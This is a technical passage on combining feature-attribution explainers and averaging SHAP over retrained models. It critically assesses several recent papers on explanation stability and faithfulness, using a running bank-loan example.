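On photographs, the average of several explainers sometimes beats every one of them, not just the typical one. Rieger and Hansen averaged five gradient-based explainers on five ImageNet networks. They scored each heatmap by replacing the image's segments one after another, most relevant first, and measuring how quickly the network's output fell. On ResNet101, the plain average scored 81.1 and the best single explainer 77.8. On the other four networks, the average led by between 0 and 1.7 points. On small images of digits and clothing, it scored about the same as the best single explainer.

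Decker and colleagues found plain averaging less successful. They ran seven explainers on 500 ImageNet photographs and measured how much adding a little noise to each photograph changed the heatmaps, where a smaller change is better.

| Network | Best single explainer | Plain average | Weights fitted for stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.515 | 0.596 | 0.424 |
| AlexNet | 0.430 | 0.480 | 0.349 |
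| ResNet18 | 0.483 | 0.529 | 0.410 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.747 | 0.586 | 0.505 |
| MLP-Mixer | 0.554 | 0.663 | 0.473 |

The plain average did worse than the best single explainer on four of the five networks. In the infidelity test, which used a partly different set of explainers and networks, it did worse on all five, though by only 0.001 on one. But the best explainer differed from network to network, so a user could not have known in advance which to pick.

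Fitted weights beat each individual explainer on both measures when tested on 200 new perturbations per image, which is an improvement over plain averaging. The result also shows that Bhatt and colleagues were too pessimistic when they inferred from an upper bound that the least sensitive combination of two explainers would put all the weight on one of them. The bound is lowest there, but a combination that gives weight to both can have lower sensitivity.

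The fitted weights varied from image to image, and for most explainers they covered nearly the whole range from 0 to 1. On some images the method discarded heatmaps that had visibly failed. It could detect these failures because measuring infidelity requires running the model on blurred images. Those runs provide the extra information about the model, and the explainers supply candidate heatmaps to check against it. The resulting heatmap therefore describes how the model responds to blurring, although the method kept its advantage when Decker and colleagues tested it with zeros or the image's mean colour instead.

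### Why the average stays inside the theorem

Suppose a user averages SHAP and Integrated Gradients scores with fixed weights, using the same baseline for both and no rescaling. Both sets of scores have the same total, so their weighted average does too. Averaging also cannot make one feature's score depend on another feature's function. The average is therefore complete and linear, and the theorem applies to it directly.

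Comparing the lists side by side instead of averaging them is not reliable either, because the pattern of disagreement may not be informative. This follows from Theorem 3.4 of Bilodeau and colleagues, although they do not discuss ensembles. For any behaviour near the input and any score, there is a single model with that behaviour whose tested feature gets that score from every complete and linear explainer. The model's output depends only on that feature, so every such explainer assigns it the whole gap and assigns zero to every other feature.

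Take a rising model $f_0$ and a falling model $f_1$ built in this way with the same score $\phi$. If $\Phi_1, \dots, \Phi_k$ are the explainers, then

$$\Phi_1(f_0) = \dots = \Phi_k(f_0) = \Phi_1(f_1) = \dots = \Phi_k(f_1).$$

The user sees $k$ copies of one list, which is the same for both models. Whatever she does with them, she rejects the null hypothesis with the same probability for both models, so her specificity and sensitivity again add up to at most 1. A weighted average returns $\phi$ if the weights sum to 1, a median also returns $\phi$, and a vote returns the same ranking for both models. Rescaling the lists first makes no difference, since identical lists stay identical.

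Fitting the weights to the prediction doesn't help either, because when all the explainers give the same attributions, every choice of weights gives the same consensus. Rules that reward agreement do worse. Rieger and Hansen's adjusted average, for example, applies no penalty because the standard deviation across the explainers is zero, even though the score is equally compatible with a rising model and a falling one.

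### Adding different baselines, or the gradient

The argument assumes that all the explainers in the ensemble are complete and linear and share one baseline. In practice, SHAP and Integrated Gradients usually have different baselines. Theorem 3.4 does not cover ensembles that mix baselines, but its construction extends to them easily. In the example below, there is one feature, the input is 0, and each model is piecewise linear between the listed outputs. The three explainers are all complete, and their baselines are the point −1, the uniform distribution on [−1, 1], and the point 1.

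| Behaviour near 0 | Outputs at −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5, 1 | Score, baseline −1 | Score, uniform baseline | Score, baseline 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rises | −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5, −3 | 1 | 0.5 | 3 |
| falls | −1, 0.5, 0, −0.5, −3 | 1 | 0.5 | 3 |

Both models have the same outputs at −1 and 1, and both average −0.5 over the whole interval. The three scores now differ, so they contain more information about the model than one score would, but that information is about the far ends of the interval and doesn't reveal the direction at 0. With more baselines, two models that match on every score would need more bends, which a neural network can have. The exception is a set of baselines whose comparisons isolate the model's behaviour near the input. For example, a point baseline very close to the input gives the difference between two nearby outputs, but the user could get the same difference by running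 the model at the two points.

The gradient is a more useful addition. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for small enough changes, the gradient distinguishes models that barely respond to a feature from those that clearly do, with perfect specificity and sensitivity. The user keeps this advantage if the gradient is shown separately, but loses it if the gradient is averaged with SHAP. If $g$ is the gradient and $c$ the SHAP score, their average is $(g + c)/2$. A rising model with $g = 1$ and $c = -1$ gets 0, and so does a falling model with $g = -1$ and $c = 1$. Both models exist, because SHAP can assign any score to either behaviour. More generally, for any average $s$ and any slope $g$, there is a model with SHAP score $2s - g$, so the average alone is again no better than random guessing.

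The same thing happens to the applicant under the bank's jagged debt term, where paying off a tenth of a step would lower her output. The gradient correctly shows this, because the slope just below her current debt is +1. But SHAP, Integrated Gradients and LIME all give debt −3, so the raw average of the four is −2, and a vote on the sign is negative by three to one.

LIME can also contribute local information if its altered inputs lie close to the original. In the loan example they don't, because LIME resets debt to average. Bilodeau and colleagues ran experiments in which they sampled LIME's altered inputs close to the original. LIME, the gradient and SmoothGrad sometimes did much better than guessing on tabular data in these experiments. On images they were as close to guessing as SHAP and Integrated Gradients, so an ensemble of these explainers would have had no reliable member.

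### Letting the explainers vote

Voting on rankings avoids the problem of units, since every explainer can put the features in order whatever its scores mean. It brings in the difficulties of elections instead. Suppose three explainers rank features A, B and C as follows:

- A over B over C;
- B over C over A;
- C over A over B.

Two of the three explainers rank feature A above feature B, two rank B above C, and two rank C above A. These majority rankings form a cycle, so no single ranking can agree with all three.

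Borda counting adds up points instead, here 2 for first place, 1 for second and 0 for last. Each feature gets 3 points, so the result is a three-way tie. The Kemeny–Young rule picks the ranking with the fewest pairwise disagreements with the ballots. Here the three original rankings tie for best, with four disagreements each. Renaming A as B, B as C and C as A leaves the same three ballots, so any rule that treats all explainers alike and all features alike must give the three features the same place. A user who wants a single top feature must therefore favour an explainer or a feature, or choose at random.

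One way to combine explainers is to give more weight to those that agree with the rest. *AGREE* (Pirie, Wiratunga and colleagues, 2023) turns each explainer's scores into ranks, measures how well it agrees with each of the others, and uses that agreement to weight the average of the ranks. The simple measure of agreement is the number of features that two explainers' top $k$ have in common. A finer one compares neighbouring cases, checking whether those that are close together in one explainer's attributions are also close in another's.

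With the jagged debt term, this procedure gives the least weight to the gradient, the only member with the right answer. AGREE ranks features from the highest score to the lowest, so the gradient's top two are income and debt, while the top two for SHAP, Integrated Gradients and LIME are income and savings. The gradient shares one top feature with each of the other three, which share both with one another. Its average overlap is therefore 1 and theirs is 5/3, so it gets three fifths of the weight that each of them gets. Pirie and colleagues test their consensus by using it to weight the features of a nearest-neighbour predictor and measuring how the predictor's performance changes. That test does not measure how the original model responds to a change in a feature.

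### A study of when voting helps

In *Ensembling Post-Hoc Image Explanations*, a paper for the ESANN neural-network conference in April 2026, Xu, Anguita and colleagues try to identify when voting works. They ran ten explainers, including Integrated Gradients, two variants of SHAP and several gradient and occlusion methods, on ImageNet and three sets of medical images, using two network architectures. They averaged each explainer's absolute scores within patches of 14 by 14 pixels and took its 20 highest-scoring patches. They combined the results by simple averaging, Borda counting, Kemeny–Young, reciprocal rank fusion (which adds up a quantity that shrinks with a patch's rank) and the Schulze method (which compares chains of pairwise majorities).

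Voting rules come with guarantees, but only under assumptions. The voters should err independently, and their rankings should scatter around the true ranking $\pi^*$ in a particular way:

$$P(\pi \mid \pi^*) \propto \exp\bigl(-\gamma\, d(\pi, \pi^*)\bigr),$$

where $d$ is the distance between two rankings and $\gamma$ controls how quickly large errors become rare. An explainer that systematically answers some other question breaks this assumption, because its rankings do not centre on $\pi^*$ at all.

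Xu and colleagues tested the effect of independence by training models on separate parts of the data and combining their explanations. The results did not differ meaningfully from those of models all trained on the same data, so they concluded that a lack of independence does little harm. That conclusion seems too strong, because splitting the data makes the models more independent but the explainers share definitions and baselines in both conditions.

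Their second experiment tested the scatter assumption. They compared votes by all ten explainers with votes by a filtered group, the smallest set of top explanations whose distances passed a statistical test of the exponential form. The table gives their results for the ResNet-18 network. Fidelity reflects how well the network still classifies after the 20 chosen patches are masked, and consistency reflects whether its predictions stay the same. Lower is better for both.

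| Method | ImageNet fidelity | ImageNet consistency | DermaMNIST fidelity | DermaMNIST consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single explainer | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Simple average | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Borda, all explainers | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Borda, filtered | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Reciprocal rank fusion, all | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| Reciprocal rank fusion, filtered | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
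| Schulze, all | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Schulze, filtered | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Kemeny–Young, all | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Kemeny–Young, filtered | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.57 |

The negative half of the result is convincing, since simple averaging lost to the best single explainer in all four columns and unfiltered votes rarely beat it. Filtering usually helped, and on DermaMNIST, a collection of skin images, the filtered votes won on both measures. But on ImageNet their consistency scores were between 0.37 and 0.43, worse than the best explainer's 0.34, which doesn't fit the conclusion that filtered votes reliably improve on the best explainer. The votes weren't always more stable either. When the team added salt-and-pepper noise to the DermaMNIST images, fidelity worsened by 0.033 for the best explainer and by at least 0.063 for every ensemble.

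It is also unclear why filtering helps. Dropping poor explainers would probably improve any ensemble, and the published table has no filtered simple average to separate that effect from the merits of the voting rules. More seriously, nobody knows $\pi^*$, so for their test Xu and colleagues measured distances from the ensemble's own ranking instead. Passing the test shows that the members cluster around their consensus in the expected pattern, which they could also do if that consensus were wrong. Xu and colleagues concede that there may be no underlying true ranking.

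### What agreement is worth

Agreement between explainers is persuasive when they could easily have disagreed if they were wrong, but often they would have agreed anyway. On the one-feature models behind the theorem, complete and linear explainers with the same baseline always agree, whether the output is rising or falling, so their agreement is no evidence for either.

Less extreme cases follow a standard formula. If $k$ explainers have errors with the same variance $\sigma^2$, and every pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, the variance of their average is

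$$\sigma^2\Bigl(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\Bigr).$$

With ten explainers and a correlation of 0.8 (an invented figure), the variance of the average is $0.82\sigma^2$, about what 1.2 independent explainers would give. Adding more explainers with the same correlation can never bring the variance below $0.8\sigma^2$. Decker and colleagues accept that "any uniform weakness might also compromise the aggregation" and recommend a diverse set of explainers. Diversity lowers the correlation, but explainers often differ because they measure different things, as with the applicant's savings, and averaging them then combines different quantities.

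Averaging works best against sampling noise. *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning* (2023) notes that this noise appears when the user takes too few samples. Averaging then has a well-defined target, the attribution that the explainer would return with unlimited samples. If separate runs have independent errors that average to zero, averaging ten runs cuts the variance to a tenth. A single run with ten times as many samples would do about as well, so combining different explainers has no special advantage here.

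A related method smooths one explainer over neighbouring inputs. Bhatt and colleagues average the SHAP scores of the training examples nearest to the input, giving closer ones more weight. This lowered the average sensitivity from 0.16 to 0.07 on census data and from 0.47 to 0.31 on hospital records. However, an applicant's explanation then describes how the bank treats people like her, which may differ from how it treats her if the model's response to the features changes near her input.

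Ensembles are also harder to manipulate than single explainers. Rieger and Hansen considered an attacker who makes nearly invisible changes to a photograph so that its heatmap resembles that of a different photograph. Attacks on one explainer carried over poorly to others. An attack aimed at the ensemble itself partly succeeded, raising the correlation with the desired heatmap by 0.54, compared with 0.74 to 0.82 for single explainers. These attackers could change only the input. Rieger and Hansen cite earlier work in which attackers who could alter the network's weights fooled every explainer considered. A bank can retrain its own model, so an ensemble offers more protection against an applicant who doctors her data than against a bank that wants to hide why it refuses people.

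## Averaging attributions over retrained models

A bank can also change its explanations without meaning to. If it retrains its model on the same data, SHAP may rank savings above income when it previously ranked income higher. One remedy is to train many models, explain each with the same explainer, and average the results. The average varies less than any single attribution. However, it describes what models of this kind tend to rely on, which may differ from what the particular model the bank uses to refuse people relies on.

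### Why retraining reorders correlated features

The cause is clearest in gradient-boosted trees. Such a model is a sum of many small decision trees, and training fits each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones.

Suppose the bank records each applicant's income twice, once from payslips and once from tax returns. The two features have correlation $\rho$ and predict repayment equally well. The first tree must split on one of them, and tiny differences in the sampled data determine which. If it splits on payslip income, it also removes much of what tax income could have contributed, because the two overlap. Payslip income is then slightly more useful to later trees, and its lead grows. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) named this effect in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*.

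Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) estimate the size of the lead in *The Attribution Impossibility*, a longer preprint from May. They assume that payslip income keeps its full signal after the first split, while tax income keeps only the part that payslip income does not predict, a share $1-\rho^2$ of its variance. The trees would then split on payslip income $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times as often as on tax income, which is 5.3 times at correlation 0.9. Their experiments at that correlation showed a lead in the same direction but a much smaller one: the ratio was 2.0 for trees with a single split, 1.3 for trees of depth 3 and 1.9 for trees of depth 6.

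Caraker and colleagues also tested the mechanism directly in the first-mover paper. They took a group of five equally important features with correlation 0.9 and measured how much of the group's importance went to the top one. This share grew steadily as they added trees to a single boosted model, but stayed flat when they spread the same number of trees over independently trained models and averaged the attributions. Making a single model bigger therefore doesn't solve the problem, and one with about 15,000 trees had the least reproducible rankings of all the methods they tried.

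Other kinds of model have the same problem for a more general reason. Take a linear model of two features with variance 1, and move an amount $\delta$ of weight from one coefficient to the other. The mean squared change in the predictions is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\delta^2 (X_1 - X_2)^2\bigr] = 2\delta^2(1-\rho).$$

At correlation 0.98 this is only $0.04\,\delta^2$, so the data do little to determine how training divides the credit. The models that fit about equally well form a Rashomon set, named after Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

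Neural networks may be affected more than trees. Caraker and colleagues trained 20 small networks on the Wisconsin breast-cancer data, a standard set of 30 measurements of tumour cells. They found that 380 of the 435 feature pairs changed order in more than 10% of comparisons. When they kept one network and only reran Kernel SHAP with different background samples, 47 pairs changed order that often. So most of the changes came from retraining rather than from SHAP's sampling noise.

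Reversals happen only when correlated features also matter about equally. In data from the lender Lending Club, a borrower's age and length of credit history have a correlation of 0.86, but age contributes about three times as much. No correlated pair in that data was unstable. Training must also involve randomness or a change in the data. XGBoost, a widely used program for boosted trees, returns the same model for every seed if it always uses all the rows and columns.

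### No fixed ranking can follow every model

Caraker and colleagues turn this into an impossibility theorem. Write $\varphi_j(f)$ for the overall importance of feature $j$ in model $f$, usually its absolute SHAP score averaged over many inputs. They ask three things of a ranking $\succ$:

- Faithful: $j \succ k$ whenever $\varphi_j(f) > \varphi_k(f)$.
- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model.
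- Total: for every pair of features, either $j \succ k$ or $k \succ j$.

The theorem is that no ranking meets all three requirements if two models put some pair of features in opposite orders. The proof takes four lines:

1. Take models $f$ and $f'$ with $\varphi_j(f) > \varphi_k(f)$ and $\varphi_k(f') > \varphi_j(f')$.
2. A total ranking has to put one of the two features first. Say $j \succ k$.
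3. A stable ranking then has $j \succ k$ for $f'$ as well.
4. But faithfulness to $f'$ requires $k \succ j$, which is a contradiction. (If the ranking had put $k$ first, $f$ would supply the contradiction.)

The theorem follows almost entirely from its definition of "stable", which requires that a ranking never change, whereas people usually call a ranking stable if it rarely changes. A ranking that never changes cannot match two models that rank a pair of features differently. The theorem would apply even if only one model in a million reversed the pair, which hardly anyone would care about.

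The contradiction does not depend on totality. Faithfulness to $f$ requires $j \succ k$ and faithfulness to $f'$ requires $k \succ j$, so no stable ranking can be faithful to both models. Allowing ties doesn't help, because a tie is faithful to neither model in this sense. The contradiction needs all three requirements only if we weaken faithfulness, so that a ranking may leave a pair undecided but may not reverse a model's order. Caraker and colleagues probably mean this weaker version, since they offer ties as the way out.

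The theorem matters more in practice when the two features play exactly symmetric roles. Swapping them turns any model into an equally good one that ranks them in the opposite order. If training favours neither, each order appears half the time, so any fixed total ranking puts the two features in the wrong order for half the models. Real features are never exactly symmetric, so how much the theorem matters for them depends on the flip rate, which has to be measured. Caraker and colleagues checked their proofs with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments, but Lean cannot check whether a definition captures what users care about.

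This difficulty is separate from the one that Bilodeau and colleagues identified. Their theorem limits what one attribution reveals about one model's behaviour near an input. The theorem about retraining would hold even for a perfect explainer, because the models themselves differ.

### Averaging M trainings

The proposed remedy is DASH, short for Diversified Aggregation of SHAP. The user trains $M$ models with different seeds, computes each feature's mean absolute SHAP score in each model, and averages:

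$$\bar\varphi_j = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\varphi_j(f_i).$$

Features whose averages are too close to separate count as tied. The deployed model stays as it was, since DASH changes only the explanation.

If the trainings are independent, the variance of $\bar\varphi_j$ is the single-model variance divided by $M$. To see how many models a particular pair needs, let $\Delta$ be the average gap between the two features' scores and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of that gap from one training to the next. Averaging leaves $\Delta$ alone and shrinks the noise to $\sigma/\sqrt{M}$. If the noise is roughly normal, the average has the wrong order with probability $\Phi(-\Delta\sqrt{M}/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Bringing this down to 5% requires $\Delta\sqrt{M}/\sigma = 1.645$, so

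$$M = 2.71\left(\frac{\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2 .$$

The least stable pair of features in the breast-cancer data, worst perimeter and worst area, has a gap of about 0.15 times the noise. This pair needs $2.71 \times (1/0.15)^2$, or about 120 models. Halving the gap would raise this to about 480. Even with 120 models, two separately trained ensembles would disagree about 9.5% of the time, because either one could have the order wrong.

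Caraker and colleagues also prove that any procedure needs at least $\sigma^2/(8\Delta^2)$ trainings to reliably tell a gap of $\Delta$ from no gap. For the breast-cancer pair that minimum is 6 models, but the standard statistical test they recommend needs about 250 to have a two-in-three chance of detecting the gap. The bound is therefore little help in choosing $M$, though it shows that the number of trainings needed grows with the square of the noise-to-gap ratio, whatever the method.

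Caraker and colleagues' proof that averaging produces exact ties covers only balanced ensembles, in which each of the correlated features is the first mover in equally many models. Random seeds achieve this balance only approximately, so the averages of two truly equal features will still differ slightly, in either direction with equal probability. If the features were ranked by their averages, the rankings from two ensembles would disagree half the time, whether each ensemble had 25 models or 2,500. For equal features, the stability comes entirely from deciding to report a tie.

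Their rule for that decision divides the average gap by its standard error and declares a tie if the result is below 1.96. A pair that passes has a real difference on average, but passing does not make a single model's ranking of the pair safe to report. With 25 models, a pair that barely passes has an average gap of 1.96/5, or about 0.39, times the noise, and about 35% of individual models would reverse it. The paper gives this figure as 2.5% plus a correction that shrinks as $M$ grows. At $M = 25$ the correction is evidently much larger than the 2.5%.

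The paper also calls the average optimal, meaning that no other unbiased estimate has a lower variance. This is true for normally distributed scores but can be false for scores with long tails. Under a Laplace distribution, for example, the median has about half the variance of the mean in large samples. The scores in the breast-cancer experiment looked roughly normal for most pairs, so plain averaging is a reasonable default there.

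In DASH, the longer procedure from the first-mover paper, Caraker and colleagues train 200 models with randomly chosen settings, discard the inaccurate ones, pick up to 30 that rely on different features, and average their attributions. On synthetic data with correlation 0.9, this was no more stable than changing only the seed. On the breast-cancer data it was more stable, scoring 0.925, against 0.862 for changing only the seed and 0.376 for a single tuned model.

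### How far the measurements support the claims

The most quoted result is a survey in which Caraker and colleagues classify 68% of 77 public datasets as unstable. They trained 20 models per dataset and counted the dataset as unstable if any pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 had its order reversed in more than 10% of the models, which means at least three. The pair could be at the bottom of the ranking. This is a much weaker criterion than the one in their introduction, which presents the 68% as the share of datasets in which the most important feature changes after retraining. Datasets with more features also have more pairs that might qualify, and the share classified as unstable was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for the rest.

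The paper calls 68% a conservative lower bound, because 20 models will often miss a pair that 10% of all models would reverse. It gives the chance of detecting such a pair as 60% in one place and 32% in another. The correct figure for a threshold of three models is 32%, while 60% would fit a threshold of two. But chance can also push a fairly stable pair over the threshold. If only 5% of models reverse a pair, at least three out of 20 will do so about 8% of the time. A dataset with 50 such pairs, if they varied independently, would almost certainly count as unstable. So the true share could be higher or lower than 68%. The survey is good evidence that retraining often reorders some correlated pair, but it doesn't show how often the main reason changes.

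The best evidence for averaging is a synthetic comparison across 20 pairs of correlated features. It included a competing method that does not rank features whose confidence intervals overlap.

| Correlation | Flip rate, single model | Flip rate, average of 25 | Flip rate, overlapping intervals left unranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16.0% | 3.8% | 0.2% |
| 0.7 | 16.4% | 3.1% | 0.8% |
| 0.9 | 18.7% | 3.7% | 3.1% |

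Averaging cut the flip rate by a factor of four or five. The competing method had an even lower flip rate, but it ranked only about 55% of the pairs.

The paper's summary gives a better result, a flip rate below 1% with 25 or more models. That figure comes from another synthetic experiment, in which single models flipped 48% of the time at correlation 0.9 instead of 18.7%. The two experiments used different numbers of features and rows, but that hardly seems enough to explain the difference. The figure also conflicts with the paper's own formula. A flip rate of 48% corresponds to a gap of about a quarter of the noise, and for such a pair two independent averages of 25 models should still disagree about 18% of the time. A reader planning to use DASH should expect results closer to the table, and much worse ones for difficult pairs.

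The breast-cancer pair from above is one of these. Its flip rate was 44.8% for single models and still 29.8% for averages of 25. The rate for averages of 50 was zero, but there were only 50 models in total, so there was only one possible ensemble of that size and nothing to compare it with. Caraker and colleagues treat this zero as the point where the method settles on the true order, but by the formula, two separate ensembles of 50 would order the pair differently about a quarter of the time.

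Part of the instability in the main breast-cancer experiment also came from the evaluation. Each seed used a different train-test split, and 162 of the 435 pairs were unstable. Fixing the test set reduced that number to 102.

Two of the paper's tables contradict each other on how much two features' effects must differ for their ranking to be stable. For a pair with correlation 0.9 and true effects that differ by 0.2 (1.1 and 0.9, for instance), the flip rate is 48% in one table and zero in the other. The tables also disagree for differences of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. Caraker and colleagues use the table showing zero to argue that instability disappears abruptly, and that a version of SHAP meant to handle correlated features therefore offers no advantage. Both conclusions are uncertain until the discrepancy is resolved.

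### Keeping only what every good model shares

Instead of averaging, one can keep only the comparisons on which every model in the Rashomon set (the set of good models) agrees. This gives a partial order in which feature $j$ ranks above feature $k$ if it does so in every model, and the pair stays unranked if the models disagree. Caraker and colleagues credit Laberge and colleagues with observing in 2023 that rankings across such sets are inherently partial.

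The linear model from earlier shows how correlation reduces the number of comparisons that survive. Suppose we accept any model whose mean squared error is within $\eta$ of the best, and measure importance by the size of the coefficient. Moving an amount $\delta$ of weight from one feature to the other costs $2\delta^2(1-\rho)$ and changes the gap between the coefficients by $2\delta$. All acceptable models therefore agree on the order only if the gap in the best model exceeds

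$$\sqrt{\frac{2\eta}{1-\rho}}.$$

With $\eta = 0.01$, the required gap is 0.14 for uncorrelated features, 0.45 at correlation 0.9 and 1.0 at correlation 0.98. Coefficients of 1.1 and 0.8 would settle the order in the first case but not in the other two.

If the deployed model belongs to the set, every comparison in the partial order holds for that model's attributions, whereas the average may rank two features in the opposite order. The partial order is also the same for every model in the set, and it gives up only totality, meaning that it may leave some pairs of features unranked. This makes it the cleanest response to the theorem under the weaker reading of faithfulness.

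However, the partial order may contain very few comparisons. One unusual but accurate model is enough to remove a comparison, and a slightly larger $\eta$ can remove many. The order is also hard to compute, because for most model classes nobody can search the whole Rashomon set. Checking 25 trained models guarantees agreement only among those 25. The partial order also compares the same scores as before, so it doesn't show how the model's output would respond to a change in a feature.

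### Averaging the models instead

Another option is to average the models' predictions first and explain the combined model. In *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (ICML 2026), Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues argue that this usually gives more accurate results. On the paper's ICML page, they compare averaging explanations to having several juries each hear one witness and then pool their verdicts, and explaining the combined model to having one jury hear all the witnesses.

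Their goal is to learn about the data, so they define a feature's true importance by the best possible predictor, not by any trained model. Their main example is LOCO (leave one covariate out), which trains a second model without the feature and measures how much the prediction error rises. Errors in the trained models therefore affect the importance scores. Averaging the models' predictions before computing the scores reduces these errors, because an averaged prediction has a smaller squared error than a typical individual prediction, whereas averaging the finished scores leaves the errors in.

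For $B$ models whose outputs have correlation $r$, Paillard and colleagues derive

$$\psi_{\text{ens}} - \psi_\star \approx \Bigl(r + \frac{1-r}{B}\Bigr)(\psi_{\text{sub}} - \psi_\star),$$

where $\psi_\star$ is the true importance, $\psi_{\text{ens}}$ is the importance in the combined model and $\psi_{\text{sub}}$ is the average of the separate importances. With ten models and a correlation of 0.5, combining the models first would leave 55% of the error. The derivation treats the models' systematic errors with and without the feature as if they cancelled, and they need not. A LOCO score is a difference between two prediction errors, so making both models more accurate does not guarantee a more accurate difference. The case for the method therefore rests mostly on the experiments.

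Those experiments are fairly convincing. On three synthetic functions with 20 features, explaining the combined model consistently gave importances closer to the truth. Averaging the separate importances sometimes gave less variable results, but they were further off on average. On gene data from 572 breast-cancer patients, Paillard and colleagues kept ten genes known to distinguish the subtypes and shuffled the values of 40 others among patients. The combined model's ranking recovered the ten known genes sooner.

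They also predicted body mass index from blood proteins in 46,382 participants in the UK Biobank, a large health study. The combined model explained 62% of the variance, and the separate models explained 54% on average. The combined model gave clear importance to IGFBP-1 and IGFBP-2, two proteins linked to insulin and fat mass, but their scores averaged over the separate models were hard to distinguish from zero.

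How much combining helps depends on the importance measure. It also helped with SAGE, which uses Shapley values to divide a model's accuracy among the features. It made almost no difference for measures that shuffle or resample one feature while keeping the same model. For Integrated Gradients, the attribution of an average of models equals the average of their attributions. The same is true of SHAP if the scores keep their signs and all the models share a baseline.

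Taking absolute values before averaging breaks this equivalence. If a feature scores +1 for an applicant in one model and −1 in another, the average absolute score is 1, but the score in the combined model is 0. The first number measures how much a typical model relies on the feature, and the second measures how much the combined model does.

The two groups therefore disagree less than they appear to. In the first-mover paper, Caraker and colleagues reject Paillard's advice to explain a single ensemble, and cite the poor results of their 15,000-tree model as the extreme case. But that model is one long sequence of trees that depend on each other, while Paillard and colleagues average models trained separately. The DASH procedure in the first-mover paper averages tables of signed SHAP scores, so with a shared baseline it gives exactly the scores one would get by averaging the selected models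 and explaining the averaged model.

### Whose behaviour the average describes

The bank in the earlier example has two records of each applicant's income. Its deployed model computes 5 + 2 × payslip income, and an equally accurate retrained model computes 5 + 2 × tax income. Averaged over both models, the two features receive equal attributions. Suppose both records wrongly put an applicant's income one step below average. The deployed model gives her 3, so the bank refuses her. Correcting the payslip record would raise her score to 5 and get her the loan, while correcting the tax record would change nothing. The equal attributions accurately summarize the two models, but they would mislead her about the one that led to her refusal.

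Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that DASH explains what a class of models learns, and they advise people debugging a deployed model to report its own SHAP scores with a warning about instability. But they also recommend DASH for the notices in which American lenders must give the principal reasons for a refusal. In their simulation, 25 models scored 10,000 loan applications with five correlated income features. For 43.2% of the 6,602 refused applicants, the top reason depended on the model. With DASH, every applicant had a stable top reason.

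One average gives each applicant one answer by construction, so that stability shows less than it seems to. Testing it properly would mean comparing averages from separately trained ensembles. Even if those averages agreed, the bank would have used a single model to refuse each applicant, and for some applicants the main reason from that model would differ from the main reason in the average. If the notice should explain the decision actually made, the average is the wrong attribution to report. Averaging also hides from the applicant that another seed would have produced another reason, which is a fact about how the bank makes decisions, even if the bank may find it awkward.

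The same problem affects their claim that checking a model for discrimination with SHAP is a coin flip. Suppose postcode, which can stand in for race, is correlated with income and equally predictive. SHAP may rank the two features in opposite orders after two training runs. But an auditor normally examines the model in use, and two auditors who compute SHAP exactly on that model, with the same baseline and inputs, will get the same ranking. The variation comes from training, and if one version of the model relies on postcode and another doesn't, the auditor needs to know which one the bank uses to make decisions.

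For other purposes, people want the average. A biologist choosing proteins for further study doesn't care about the quirks of one training run. If two measurements tie, someone deciding which to keep collecting learns that they may be interchangeable, and can test a model that uses only the cheaper one. A bank choosing between training methods may also want to know which features the models from each method tend to rely on.

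The user still has to choose which attribution method to average. If two proteins carry nearly the same information, LOCO gives both almost no importance, because a model can do without either as long as it has the other. Averaged SHAP scores divide the credit between them. Averaging over more retrained models will make either result more stable, but it won't show which is more useful.

A bank that wants stable explanations that are faithful to its own decisions could deploy the average of its 25 models and explain that average. In the Biobank study, the combined model was also more accurate. However, the bank would have to run 25 models for every application, and equally important features could still switch ranks when it retrained. Averaging also wouldn't help with questions about small changes, because SHAP with a fixed baseline remains complete and linear when the model is an average,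 so the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues still applies.

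## Choosing an explanation for one stated task

Suppose the refused applicant asks whether paying off debt would raise her score. Under the bank's jagged debt term, a payment of less than about 0.71 steps lowers the score, a larger one raises it, and a payment of about 1.14 steps gets her the loan. Reading the gradient as advice not to pay would be right for small payments, and reading SHAP's −3 as advice to pay would be right for large ones. Which explainer serves her better therefore depends on how much she can pay.

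This suggests that the user first state the question, including the size of the change, and define a right answer in terms that someone could check. Then she picks an explainer that ought to answer the question and measures how often it errs on cases where she knows the answer. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) argues that the field has mostly started from the algorithm instead. LIME, for example, was introduced without a definition of which features would be correct to highlight, so whatever it highlighted counted as important.

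### Three questions about one feature

Stating the question takes care, because even "what happens if this feature changes?" is ambiguous. In a two-feature example from Haufe and colleagues, the feature $X_2$ is unrelated to the target $Y$ but contaminates the other feature, so that $X_1 = Y - X_2$. The best model adds the two features, which cancels the contamination and recovers $Y$ exactly.

If someone edits the entry for $X_2$ and leaves $X_1$ alone, the model's output changes by the same amount. If $X_2$ changes in the world, $X_1$ moves in the opposite direction and the output does not change. A scientist might instead ask whether $X_2$ is associated with the target, and it is not. The gradient gives $X_2$ a score of 1, which is correct for the edit but would mislead anyone who took it as the effect of a change in the world or as evidence of an association with the target.

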